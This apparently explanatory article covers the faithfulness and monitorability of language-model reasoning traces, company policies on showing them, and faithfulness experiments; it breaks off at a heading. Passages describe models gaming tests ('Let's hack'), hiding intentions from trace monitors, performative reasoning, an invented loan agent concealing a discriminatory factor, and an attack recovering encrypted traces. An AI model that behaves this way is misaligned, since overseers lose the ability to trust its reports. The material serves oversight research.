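# Displayed AI reasoning: whether chain-of-thought logs are reliable and safe to keep

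## What a reasoning trace is and where it ends up

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought or a scratchpad, is the text that a language model writes before it answers or acts, and then uses as input. It can range from a line of working for a sum to many pages for a long programming job. The leading AI companies now train their models to write these traces, and their products may show, shorten, hide or store the text.

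The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' joint industry body, says that nobody can guarantee a reasoning trace perfectly reflects the computation inside the model, though in current models the two often correlate. This raises the question of how far a trace reveals why a model decided as it did. A second question is whether it is wise to keep the text afterwards, since a record that helps an investigator can also expose private information that passed through the model. The answers to both depend on how models come to write traces at all.

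### Why writing a step down helps

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network takes in all the text so far and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text until the answer is complete.

Each run of the network passes through a fixed stack of layers, however hard the problem, and each layer works on the output of those below it. A layer can use what the network computed for earlier tokens, but only results from lower in the stack, so a long enough chain of dependent steps runs out of layers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes how the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, gets around this limit. Information can pass from a high layer back to a low one only through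 a written token. The network finishes a step near the top of the stack and outputs the result as a word, which then becomes input at the bottom and can be processed through the whole stack again.

Addition with carrying shows the effect on a small scale. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues trained models to write out sums such as 29 + 57 column by column. 9 and 7 make 16, so the model writes 6 and carries 1; then 2, 5 and the carried 1 make 8, giving 86. At the second column, the model doesn't have to work out the carry again because it is already in the text. The researchers also expected that a harder problem could get more text, and so more computation, and that small internal errors would be less likely to build up because each intermediate result must be written as a definite token. They found that reading the scratchpads helped them spot the models' mistakes,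 which is a modest early version of what people now want from traces.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that a transformer must use its trace as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks. On easier tasks it may still write out its steps, but only because it tends to, and nothing in its design prevents it from leaving some out.

How much of its reasoning a model has to write down depends on how much it can do in one run. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, relays a report that OpenAI built its Astra model with a technique that lets it do more before it has to write anything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems.

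### From scratchpads to reasoning models

In 2021, Nye and colleagues at MIT and Google trained models to add numbers of up to eight digits and tested them on numbers of up to ten. Even the largest model failed without a scratchpad, but models above a certain size learned the task with one and applied the method to the longer numbers, the larger models more successfully. On evaluating polynomials, a scratchpad raised the accuracy of a specially trained model from 31.8% to 50.7%. But on predicting the output of real Python programs, with only 374 training tasks, the model got 10% right by answering directly and 5% with a scratchpad. The scratchpad helped there only after the team added more training data.

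Early in 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google reported in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that large models could do much the same without special training. They put eight worked examples before the question, each with its steps written out, and the model imitated the pattern. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on a set of school-level word problems. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) produced chains that were "fluent but illogical" and did worse than when they answered straight away.

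Wei and colleagues also tested whether the content and position of the reasoning mattered. In one variant, the model wrote only a row of dots, as long as the equation it needed, before answering. In another, it gave the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. Neither did noticeably better than answering directly. So for those models, the gain did not come just from producing more tokens, or from worked examples helping the model draw on stored knowledge. It depended on writing out the steps before the answer. This is decent evidence that the written steps helped produce the answer, but much weaker evidence that they fully described how the model reached it. Wei and colleagues called it an open question how to characterise the computation behind an answer.

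In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write a reasoning trace without being prompted to. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described it as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" prompts that users had been trying since 2022. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, an automatic check or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Models that have learned in this way to write long traces before answering are called reasoning models. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a competition for strong American school students, on a single try, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. Accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on the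 trace.

OpenAI described its method only in outline. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI published a comparable method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The first model in that paper, R1-Zero, had to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. It was rewarded for a correct answer and for keeping to the format, but the reasoning itself was not scored. The model made sixteen attempts at each question, and the training took each attempt's score, subtracted the group's average and divided by the standard deviation. If four of the sixteen are right, and we ignore the format reward, each right attempt counts about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training then makes everything in the right attempts more likely, including the trace, and everything in the wrong ones less likely.

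R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over about 10,000 training steps. Its traces grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, though no one had asked for longer ones. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common, as the model began to go back over its own steps. But the traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. For the successor, R1, the company started from thousands of examples written in a conversational style and added a reward for the share of words in the right language. These changes made the traces easier to read but slightly reduced the model's accuracy. R1's prose is therefore readable partly because the company trained it to be, and readers should be careful about taking it as a sign of how the network works inside.

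Rewarding only the result may also make a trace more revealing. Korbak and colleagues point out that when an ordinary chatbot reasons aloud on request, training has pushed that text to look helpful and harmless, like everything else the chatbot writes. Training rewards a reasoning model's trace only through the final answer, so the trace may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat.

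### What one run of an agent leaves behind

Much of the interest in traces now concerns agents, which are models that work in a loop with tools. The model writes a request, for instance to open a file, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model reads the result and continues, often with more reasoning in between, until it writes a closing message. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explains that agents can browse the internet, run code and work with other agents.

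A run of this kind produces a raw trace, which is the reasoning exactly as the model wrote it, and often a reasoning summary, which is a shorter version written by another model. It also produces a final message and an action record, which lists the tools the agent called, the inputs it gave them and the results they returned. The trace, the action record and the visible messages make up the transcript. A trace stored after the run is called a reasoning log.

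Different parties usually hold these pieces. When a business rents a model over the internet, the AI company keeps the readable raw trace to itself, partly for safety and competitive reasons. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide from the time of GPT-5.5, states that the company charges for reasoning tokens but does not expose them. In one sample response, they make up 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens. Customers can request a summary. Anthropic's documentation states that the reasoning text customers see is never the raw trace.

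A customer can hold a raw trace without being able to read it. Both companies can return the trace as an encrypted block, which the customer's software sends back with the next request so that the model can continue from where it stopped. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna looked through the session files that Anthropic's coding agent had saved on his disk and found a 600-character signature instead of the reasoning he expected.

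The action record is easier to get than the reasoning trace. When the customer's own software runs the tools, the customer already has the inputs and results, and the AI company receives them too because the model has to read them. With models that anyone can download and run, whoever runs the model can see both the actions and the raw trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells people who host its open model to return the raw trace by default, which OpenAI's own hosted service does not do.

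In a hypothetical example, a lender uses a rented AI agent to screen loan applications. The lender's policy is to approve applicants whose debt payments take less than 36% of their income, decline those above 45%, and leave the cases in between to judgment. For one applicant in between, the agent fetches a reference from her employer and then declines her application.

| What the run leaves behind | Invented loan case | Who normally holds it |
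|---|---|---|
| Raw trace, before the tool call | "Income not yet confirmed. Get the employer's reference." | The AI company; the lender has at most an encrypted copy |
| Action record | Tool: fetch reference. Input: applicant's file number. Result: "Earns 3,000 a month. Careful worker, though often away for hospital appointments this year." | The lender, with a copy at the AI company |
| Raw trace, after the tool call | "Income confirmed. Debt payments are 1,230 of 3,000, or 41%. Policy leaves this to judgment. Too high for this loan. Decline." | The AI company; the lender has at most an encrypted copy |
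| Reasoning summary | "Confirmed income and compared it with existing debt." | The lender, if it asked for one |
| Final message | "We cannot offer this loan because your debt payments are high for your income." | The applicant, the lender and the AI company |

Because the case is invented, we can stipulate that the remark about hospital appointments tipped the decision. If the employer had left it out, the same agent would have approved the same applicant at the same 41%. No document in the table contains that fact. The agent didn't need to write it down either, since letting one remark count against an applicant doesn't take the kind of long calculation that forces a model to use its trace.

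### Readable, correct, faithful, monitorable

People judge traces by four properties that they easily confuse. A trace is readable if a person can follow it. It is correct if its facts are true and its steps are valid. It is faithful to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well someone can tell what a model is doing, including misconduct, from its trace, actions or outputs.

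The loan trace is readable and its claims are correct, since 1,230 is 41% of 3,000 and the policy leaves such cases to judgment. But it is unfaithful on the one point that mattered, the hospital remark. An auditor who checked the arithmetic and found no error would have learned nothing about that remark.

A trace can also have one of these properties and lack another. The small models that Wei and colleagues tested wrote readable chains that were wrong. R1-Zero got most of its competition problems right, but its working was hard to read. A right answer does not guarantee right steps. Wei and colleagues checked fifty correct answers from one model and found sound reasoning in forty-eight. In the other two, the model had reached the correct number by coincidence. A wrong trace can still be faithful. If a model drops the carry in 29 + 57, writes 76 in its scratchpad and copies 76 into its answer,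 the scratchpad shows where the mistake came from.

Readers most easily confuse faithfulness with monitorability. A trace can omit much of a model's reasoning and still reveal misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, and a monitor (a person or, more often, another model that reads the trace) needs only that line to raise an alarm. Conversely, a model could conceivably really work through its trace but use the words in a private sense that no reader could decode. Korbak and colleagues doubt that current models do this, because the models learned language from human writing and tend to use it as people do. Their more practical worry is a trace that contains only harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays inside the network. They therefore want separate tests for how readable a trace is, whether changing it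 changes the answer, and how often a monitor catches misbehaviour.

Monitorability also depends on what the reader is looking for. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) defines it in terms of identifying "particular aspects" of a model's actions. The loan agent's trace might well reveal an attempt to approve a forged application, yet be useless for detecting that the agent holds illness against people. The same study predicts that models will be harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable.

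A trace is only part of the evidence, however. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) notes that monitors may read an agent's actions, its trace, or both. In the loan case, a monitor with only the trace would find nothing to object to, while one that also had the action record would see that the agent received the hospital remark just before the refusal. That timing is only grounds for suspicion, because the agent had to open the reference anyway to confirm the applicant's income.

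## What users and developers are shown of a model's reasoning

The monitor in the loan case had both the trace and the action record, so it could compare them. A lender that rents the agent usually has only the action record. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google send customers at most a summary of the reasoning, while DeepSeek sends the whole raw trace.

### What each company sends

A program that calls an OpenAI model gets back the answer and a count of the reasoning tokens. OpenAI adds a summary only if the request asks for one, and for its latest models the customer may have to verify its organisation first. In OpenAI's own example, someone asks for the capital of France. The model's answer is six words long, while the summary is more than seventy and mentions adding "just a hint of that charm" for which Paris is famous. Although a summariser wrote it, the summary is in the first person and reads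 like the model thinking aloud.

Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, lists three settings customers can choose from for displaying a model's reasoning. "Omitted" returns an empty field in place of the reasoning and is the default on newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. "Summarized" fills the field with a summary. "Updates", in beta, leaves the reasoning blank but shows short notes between an agent's tool calls, for instance that the agent has found the cause of a login bug and is about to edit the file.

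The model writes these notes for the person watching it work, not as reasoning. Under the "summarized" setting they look exactly like the reasoning summaries, so someone who reads the log later may mistake them for part of the model's reasoning. Anthropic also withholds some passages for safety reasons, and several of its models may refuse to repeat their reasoning in the answer.

Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers models up to Gemini 3.5, says that developers get only the final output unless they switch summaries on. Even then, there may be no summary if the model reasoned too little about a simple request or if its reasoning took the form of images.

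DeepSeek's models return their reasoning to the customer's software as ordinary text next to the answer. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* requires agent software to send that reasoning back with every later request once the model has called a tool, or the service rejects the request. The customer therefore has to keep the raw trace at least until the conversation ends.

| Company | Readable reasoning by default | Readable reasoning on request | Encrypted copy for the customer |
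|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | Summary | Yes, when OpenAI does not store the conversation |
| Anthropic | None on newer models | Summary, or progress notes only | Yes |
| Google | None | Summary | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Raw trace | Raw trace | No |

Suppose the lender paid to use a current model from OpenAI or Anthropic and kept the default settings. If the applicant complained and the lender checked its log, it would find the refusal, the employer's reference and perhaps a long string of random-looking characters, but no readable reasoning.

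### Why customers hold text they cannot read

That string is the encrypted block that lets the model continue its reasoning on the next request. The AI company could keep the text on its own servers instead, but some customers require it to store nothing, and many programs manage the conversation history themselves. The customer's software therefore carries the block but can neither read nor alter it, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* on his blog Cryptography Engineering. The company's servers check the block for tampering before the model continues.

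This means the company doesn't have to store the trace, but the customer is left with a record it can't inspect. An auditor would need the company's help to read the block.

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's encrypted blocks, including personal data in logs that users had published. The companies fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. On its newest models, OpenAI discards a block if someone has edited the conversation before it. Panfilov and colleagues still call the text "semi-hidden", because a model must be able to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it.

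### How the raw trace disappeared from view

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, ChatGPT users saw a summary of its reasoning. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from Asimov's Addendum, recounts that developers who paid for every reasoning token did not get even a summary at first. By contrast, DeepSeek's developer guide told customers that they could "view, display, and distill" the reasoning text of its early reasoning models. Distilling here means training another model on the text.

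Anthropic followed in February 2025 by showing the raw traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), the company argued that the traces would help users understand and check answers. It added that its researchers had used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its statements to identify possible deception, and that many people found the traces interesting. But it called the display a research preview and promised to reconsider it for later models.

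With Claude 4, Anthropic began summarising long reasoning traces. In *Introducing Claude 4*, it announced that a smaller model would condense them, and that only about 5% of traces needed this because most were short enough to show in full. Customers who wanted all of the raw text could ask the sales team for a "Developer Mode". Amazon's cloud service, AWS, also offers Claude, and its guide *Differences in thinking across model versions* describes the change more simply, as full output from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and summarised output from Claude 4.

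By November 2026, Anthropic's newer models returned no reasoning text unless the customer asked for it, and McCanna reported that getting the full text required an enterprise agreement. Less than two years earlier, Anthropic had shown nearly all of the reasoning by default. The company says the main benefit of the "omitted" setting is speed, because the answer starts to arrive sooner. It justifies showing summaries instead of raw text as a way of "preventing misuse".

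### The arguments for hiding traces

One kind of misuse is distillation by rivals. A competitor that has only a model's answers must get its own model to work out how to reach them, but one that has the traces can also train on the reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues call reasoning a far denser training signal than the final answer. They also found a hint that such distillation may have happened already. When they started the Chinese model Kimi K3 off with part of a recovered Claude trace, both its reasoning and its answer shifted towards Claude's style, and they saw no comparable shift in other models. But a shift in style alone can't establish what a company trained on.

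In 2024, OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding o1's reasoning. Willison took this to mean that the company did not want others training models on work it had paid for. OpenAI's developer guide now describes removing reasoning blocks in certain cases as one of its safeguards against distillation.

A trace can also contain harmful material even when the answer doesn't. For example, a model may need to consider how an attack works to give safe advice about it. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic encrypted only the dangerous part of a trace, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and child safety, and told the user that part of the reasoning was unavailable. This suggests that harmful passages alone don't justify hiding every trace. But Anthropic also had a broader worry that people could study the visible reasoning to find better ways around a model's safeguards,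 which hiding a few passages would not prevent.

OpenAI's remaining argument concerned monitoring, which can reveal a plan to manipulate a user only if the model writes the plan down. OpenAI wrote that it therefore could not train the trace to follow its policies or please users, and that it did not want to show the untrained trace to the public. Asimov's Addendum explains that a company that displayed its traces would be tempted to clean them up in training, and the model might then learn to leave out its bad intentions without giving them up. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that strong supervision of a trace can have this effect.

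The weak point in this argument is the assumption that a company that shows a model's reasoning will also train it. Anthropic displayed Claude 3.7's reasoning without applying the character training it uses for the model's answers, and accepted that the reasoning would sound detached and contain some half-baked ideas. So a company can show reasoning without training it, at least for a while. But DeepSeek accepted a small loss of accuracy when it used a language reward to make R1's reasoning more readable, which is a mild example of the pressure that OpenAI wanted to avoid.

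Anthropic also raised the more speculative possibility that models will start to hide some of their reasoning if they learn during training that people will see it, even if nobody scores the text.

Summaries avoid part of the problem because the company can make them as polite as its customers like without changing the trace. According to Anthropic, the model that did the reasoning never receives the summary. Summaries are therefore a sensible choice for a company that wants to preserve the raw text for its own monitors, but they are much less useful to anyone outside the company.

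### What customers and outside researchers lose

Willison, who builds software on these models, objected on the day o1 came out that hiding key details of how the model handled a complicated prompt was "a big step backwards". A developer whose agent keeps failing wants to know whether it misread the instructions or made a mistake later. Google recommends that developers use its summaries to understand failures and improve their prompts, but that works only if the summary includes the step where the error occurred.

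OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also charge customers for the full trace, including text they cannot see, so customers have to trust the company's token count. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that hiding the traces had disadvantages, and tried to make up for them by training the model to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in the answer. This helps someone who wants a fuller explanation, but the model still determines which ideas are included.

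Panfilov and colleagues are more worried about how hiding the reasoning affects safety researchers. Those outside the companies mostly lack raw traces from the leading commercial models, so they have to guess at the reasoning from summaries. When the flaw in the encryption briefly made the text readable, researchers could use it to test long-standing hypotheses, including ones about how a model reasons about its own alignment or the system scoring its work. The group would like a wider community to contribute to oversight, not just a few people inside the companies.

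The objection to hiding traces from everyone is strong. OpenAI's argument about pressure gives little reason to refuse access to a small number of safety researchers under contract, since rudeness or clumsy wording would hardly bother them. Outside access would also let someone check that the company had left the trace alone. Distillation is a harder worry to answer, since any customer could pass the text to a competitor, but a contract and a limited number of readers would reduce that risk too.

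### How summaries compare with raw traces

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* directly compared recovered traces with their summaries, using problems from AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition. The researchers kept only traces whose recovered length was within 5% of the length the company reported, which left 18 from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol. AI tools flagged possible discrepancies, and the researchers checked every summary against its trace by hand.

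Across Claude models, the raw text was about five times as long as the summary. That ratio does not show how much important content the summaries lost, because raw traces can be repetitive and hard to follow. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title as the paper, highlighted a passage in which GPT-5.5 plans some web design and writes, "Need app.css truncated. Need maybe not need." Most customers would prefer a summary to pages of similar text.

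One summary covered only the end of the trace, where the model considered how to format its answer, and contained no mathematics. In 9 of the 18 Opus traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it. It may have memorized the answers, since the competition problems were public, or computed them without writing out the steps. Customers would want to know about this in either case, and a summary that presented such a trace as an ordinary derivation would mislead them.

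However, the comparison is small and covers only one mathematics competition. It shows that a summary can miss the substance of a trace, but it provides little evidence of how often that happens and none of how well summaries work for a decision like the lender's.

### Does seeing the reasoning help people?

The case for showing traces assumes that people can use them, and reading the raw text may not be enough for that. *ReTrace* (2025) compared plain traces with two interactive charts of the same reasoning. People described the model's strategy better with the charts, with a median score of 1.5 on a three-point scale compared with 1 for the raw text. Their median error in judging the phases of the reasoning was 14.6 percentage points with the raw text and 0.3 with the charts. This gap is not surprising, because the charts lay out the phases for the reader, but several participants had not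 realised from the text how much of its effort the model spent re-evaluating its work. Each condition had only about fifteen people, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

A reader who follows the steps may still trust a wrong answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), researchers gave different groups of people raw traces, summaries of traces, or explanations a model had written after answering. Participants could not check the answers themselves. Raw traces and after-the-fact explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call them "persuasive but not informative". This is worrying for members of the public who ask about medicine or law, but it is weaker evidence about programmers who can test the code by running it.

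*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed with a model's verdict and reported more trust in the model tended to catch fewer errors in its reasoning. This correlation doesn't show whether trust made people less careful or whether they kept trusting the model because they had missed the errors. Participants were especially poor at noticing missing steps. The researchers suggest this is partly because readers fill in unstated premises, as people do with ordinary arguments. The fault in the loan agent's trace is also an omission, since the trace never mentions the hospital appointments.

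One small experiment did find that explanations helped. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), twenty volunteers answered twelve questions about how far to trust someone or something, with and without explanations from a model. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. However, these explanations were written for the reader and were not raw traces. People would also have done better just by believing the model if it was usually right, so the result is compatible with the finding that explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct.

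There is still little evidence on how people use displayed reasoning. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) notes that earlier work gives limited guidance on what to measure. It proposes testing separately whether people notice the structure of the reasoning, find its errors and adjust their trust accordingly. None of the experiments described here followed developers or auditors through weeks of real work, where they could check a suspicion raised by the trace against the record of actions.

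## Whether the written steps produce the answer

Even if a reader catches every error and gap in a trace, it explains the model's answer only if the written steps helped produce that answer, and sometimes they don't. A model can already have an answer and still write plausible steps towards it, just as a pupil who has seen the answer key can still fill in the working. Researchers therefore treat faithfulness as a question of whether the steps help cause the answer. Their basic experiment is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes too.

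### Two routes to an answer

When a model writes its answer, its input contains both the prompt and the trace. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, distinguish two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the trace and one direct. If the answer depends only on the direct route, the trace can look sensible without having influenced the answer. *CASE* (2026) starts from the same two routes and closes the direct one by blocking the network's access to the prompt while it writes the answer.

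Jia and colleagues require a faithful trace to be sufficient, necessary and complete. A trace is sufficient if it alone leaves little uncertainty about the answer, necessary if changing it changes the answer, and complete if the prompt tells you almost nothing more about the answer once you know the trace.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and writes a trace for each. We delete the traces, make the model answer again immediately, and find that 30 answers change. The model may have needed its trace on more than those 30 questions, because a model that has to guess without its trace will repeat its old answer half the time. If it guesses whenever it lacks a trace it needed, 30 changes suggest that it needed the trace on about 60 of the 100 questions. We should also rerun the questions with the traces left in, because the software usually picks tokens partly at random and a few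 answers might change anyway. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a very simple version of this test, which replaces the whole trace with three dots and counts the trace as unfaithful if the answer stays the same.

To test sufficiency, we give the traces without the questions to a second model and ask it to predict the answers. If it gets 95 right, the traces are nearly always sufficient, even though the first model needed them for only about 60 questions. A trace that ends with "so the answer is yes" is sufficient even if the first model never used it.

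Jia and colleagues define sufficiency and completeness in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no answer, entropy is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely, about 0.47 bits when one has a 90% chance, and 0 when the answer is certain. A trace is sufficient when H(A|C), the entropy of the answer A for someone who knows the trace C, is low. It is complete when knowing the prompt P as well hardly lowers that figure:

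I(P;A|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|P,C) ≈ 0

Under this formula, any trace that settles the answer counts as complete, because the prompt can't remove uncertainty that the trace has already removed. The loan agent's trace is complete in this sense because it ends with "Decline". The trace was also necessary if the agent relied on that word when it wrote to the applicant, as it may well have done. The trace could therefore pass all three tests without mentioning the hospital appointments, because the employer's remark had its effect before the agent wrote the verdict down. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a stricter standard, which requires a complete explanation to disclose every critical cause of the conclusion. The loan trace fails that standard, but an experimenter couldn't discover this by editing only the trace.

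### Cutting, corrupting and rewording a trace

Later studies still adapt the tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tested a chatbot with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 traces for each question. The traces averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards.

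In one test, researchers cut the trace short and made the model answer from what was left. They first removed the whole trace, then kept only its first sentence, then its first two, and so on. If the answer is the same after one sentence as after six, the later sentences probably did not produce it. The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

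In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The right answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the second model changed the 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. In this case, the written number clearly affected the answer.

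A rewording test checked whether a model's choice of words carries information in a code that people can't read. A model that could not see the question paraphrased the beginning of the trace, and the original model finished it. Accuracy hardly changed, which makes a hidden code unlikely for that model. Replacing the trace with rows of dots did not help the model answer, as Wei and colleagues had found before.

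Larger models relied less on what they wrote. On seven of the eight sets of questions, writing a trace changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, reliance fell as the models grew and rose as the sums got harder. Greater reliance did not always mean greater accuracy, because a trace can lead to a wrong answer as well as a right one. On a set of logic questions, the trace changed the answer fairly often but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

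Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they could not check their tests against the model's internal reasoning, because they had no separate way to observe it. The tests are also weakened because cutting a trace removes information as well as reasoning. *CRoS* (2026) reports that when training rewarded models for being sensitive to such cuts, their traces became less informative and often failed to derive the answer. The models therefore guessed more, and their answers changed more easily. Rewarding sensitivity to inserted errors made models explore less and correct themselves less. In both cases, training could raise the faithfulness score by making the reasoning worse.

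Jia and colleagues also found a problem with a removal score, which measures how far the answer probabilities shift when a model loses access to its trace. They compared two models on questions where a hint in the prompt had changed the answer. One model acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its traces and the other in 54.3%, yet the second model had the higher removal score. A different measure, which estimates how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each part of the input, ranked the first model higher, as expected. A comparison of two models is enough to cast doubt on the removal score, but it is weak evidence for the alternative.

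### How models handle a planted error

Much of the evidence from 2026 comes from planting errors in longer traces. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, did so with Gemma-2-9B, a small model that anyone can download. They took questions the model had answered correctly, changed one step of the trace, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there.

| Questions | Model's usual accuracy | Planted error led to a wrong answer |
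|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the model found the questions, the more often the error carried through to the answer. These rates are not quite comparable, because the school maths traces were given altered numbers or operations while the others were given false statements, so Jia and Mu ran the missing combinations. False statements misled the model in 6.5% of cases on school maths, and altered numbers misled it in 64.5% of cases on harder arithmetic. Difficulty therefore mattered far more than the type of error. The results don't clearly show that difficulty makes a model rely more on its trace, since a model that struggles with a subject is also worse at noticing mistakes in it.

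Jia and Mu conclude that on easy tasks the model ignores its own reasoning. But a model that reaches the right answer after a planted error may have either ignored the wrong step or noticed and corrected it, and correcting it means using the trace. An AI judge sorted the recoveries into these two groups, and the share it labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how the researchers worded its instructions. Two human readers labelled 500 cases, agreed with each other almost every time, and saw fewer corrections than the judge did under its main instructions. This favours Jia and Mu's interpretation, at least for that model.

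*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tries to separate the two explanations by hiding the prompt, so the model has to answer from the corrupted trace alone. A model that still answers correctly must have recovered from the error within the trace, while one that now fails was probably getting its answer from the prompt.

Much of what reasoning models learn to do is correct mistakes. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine of them on problems that all nine could solve. The researchers interrupted each trace at five points with, for example, a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters or the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic. The models usually recovered, and the larger ones did so more reliably. However, irrelevant or misleading text sometimes more than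 tripled the length of the trace.

Short expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", helped the models recover. Paraphrasing a trace removed many of them, and the models then wrote less and got more answers wrong. In the 2023 result, paraphrasing had little effect. The wording of a modern trace seems to affect the answer, but a secret code isn't needed to explain this, because the useful words are plainly visible.

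If a reasoning model still answers correctly after researchers plant an error in its trace, that is poor evidence that the trace had no effect. The model may have used the trace and corrected the error.

### Finding the answer before the text gives it

The tests so far change the text and check whether the answer changes. Researchers can also look inside the network while it writes. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The network's final operation converts the last layer's activations into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens applies that conversion to a middle layer's activations to see how probable the answer already is at that point. Researchers can also train a probe, a small program that learns from many recorded runs which patterns of activations go with which final answer. They then compare the result of either method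 with what the trace has stated so far.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. They also stopped each trace at many points and forced the model to choose an answer. For comparison, a monitor read the same part of the text and predicted the answer if the model seemed to have reached one.

On exam questions that mainly required recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well almost from the start, long before the monitor could. On a question about what people had meant by "New World Order", the probe predicted R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before R1 had written anything. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative because it reads like deliberation even though the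 answer is already settled.

On graduate-level science questions, by contrast, the probe, the forced answers and the monitor all started with low accuracy and improved together, which suggests that the model was working out the answer as it wrote. For R1, the gap between how fast the probe and the monitor improved was 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, the gap was 0.435 on the exam questions and still 0.227 on the science questions, so some of its text on hard questions may have been performative too.

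Changes of direction in a trace were mostly genuine. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations appeared about half as often per step when the probe was highly confident throughout. In a question about the programming language Python, R1 first favoured an answer that fitted version 2, then identified the question as being about version 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point. But the researchers found no consistent pattern in whether the change appeared first in the text or inside the network. An investigator therefore shouldn't assume that a change of mind happened at the sentence that states it.

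Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared when the correct answer appeared inside the model with when it appeared in the written trace, across nine open-weight models and seven benchmarks. At each step, they used the logit lens to check whether the correct answer had a probability above 30%, and searched the text to see whether that answer had appeared yet. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. In the most common type of mismatch, which made up 58.0% of mismatches, the internal signal had stopped changing but the written reasoning continued. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy almost unchanged.

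The 61.9% figure measures only timing, not the share of faithful traces, and it tracks the correct answer even when the model is heading for a wrong one. The text search is also crude. It looks for the answer's wording, so a trace that mentions the right option in passing could count as having arrived at it. Agreement across tasks ranged from 91.4% for one model on logic puzzles to 4.4% for another on a planning task.

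The planning task also shows that a trace can be useful even when it is inaccurate about when the answer formed. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs solved 98.3% of those problems, but its internal signal matched its text on only 32.9% of steps. Agreement tended to be lower on benchmarks where traces raised accuracy more, though much of this pattern comes from the planning task.

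### The text after the answer is settled

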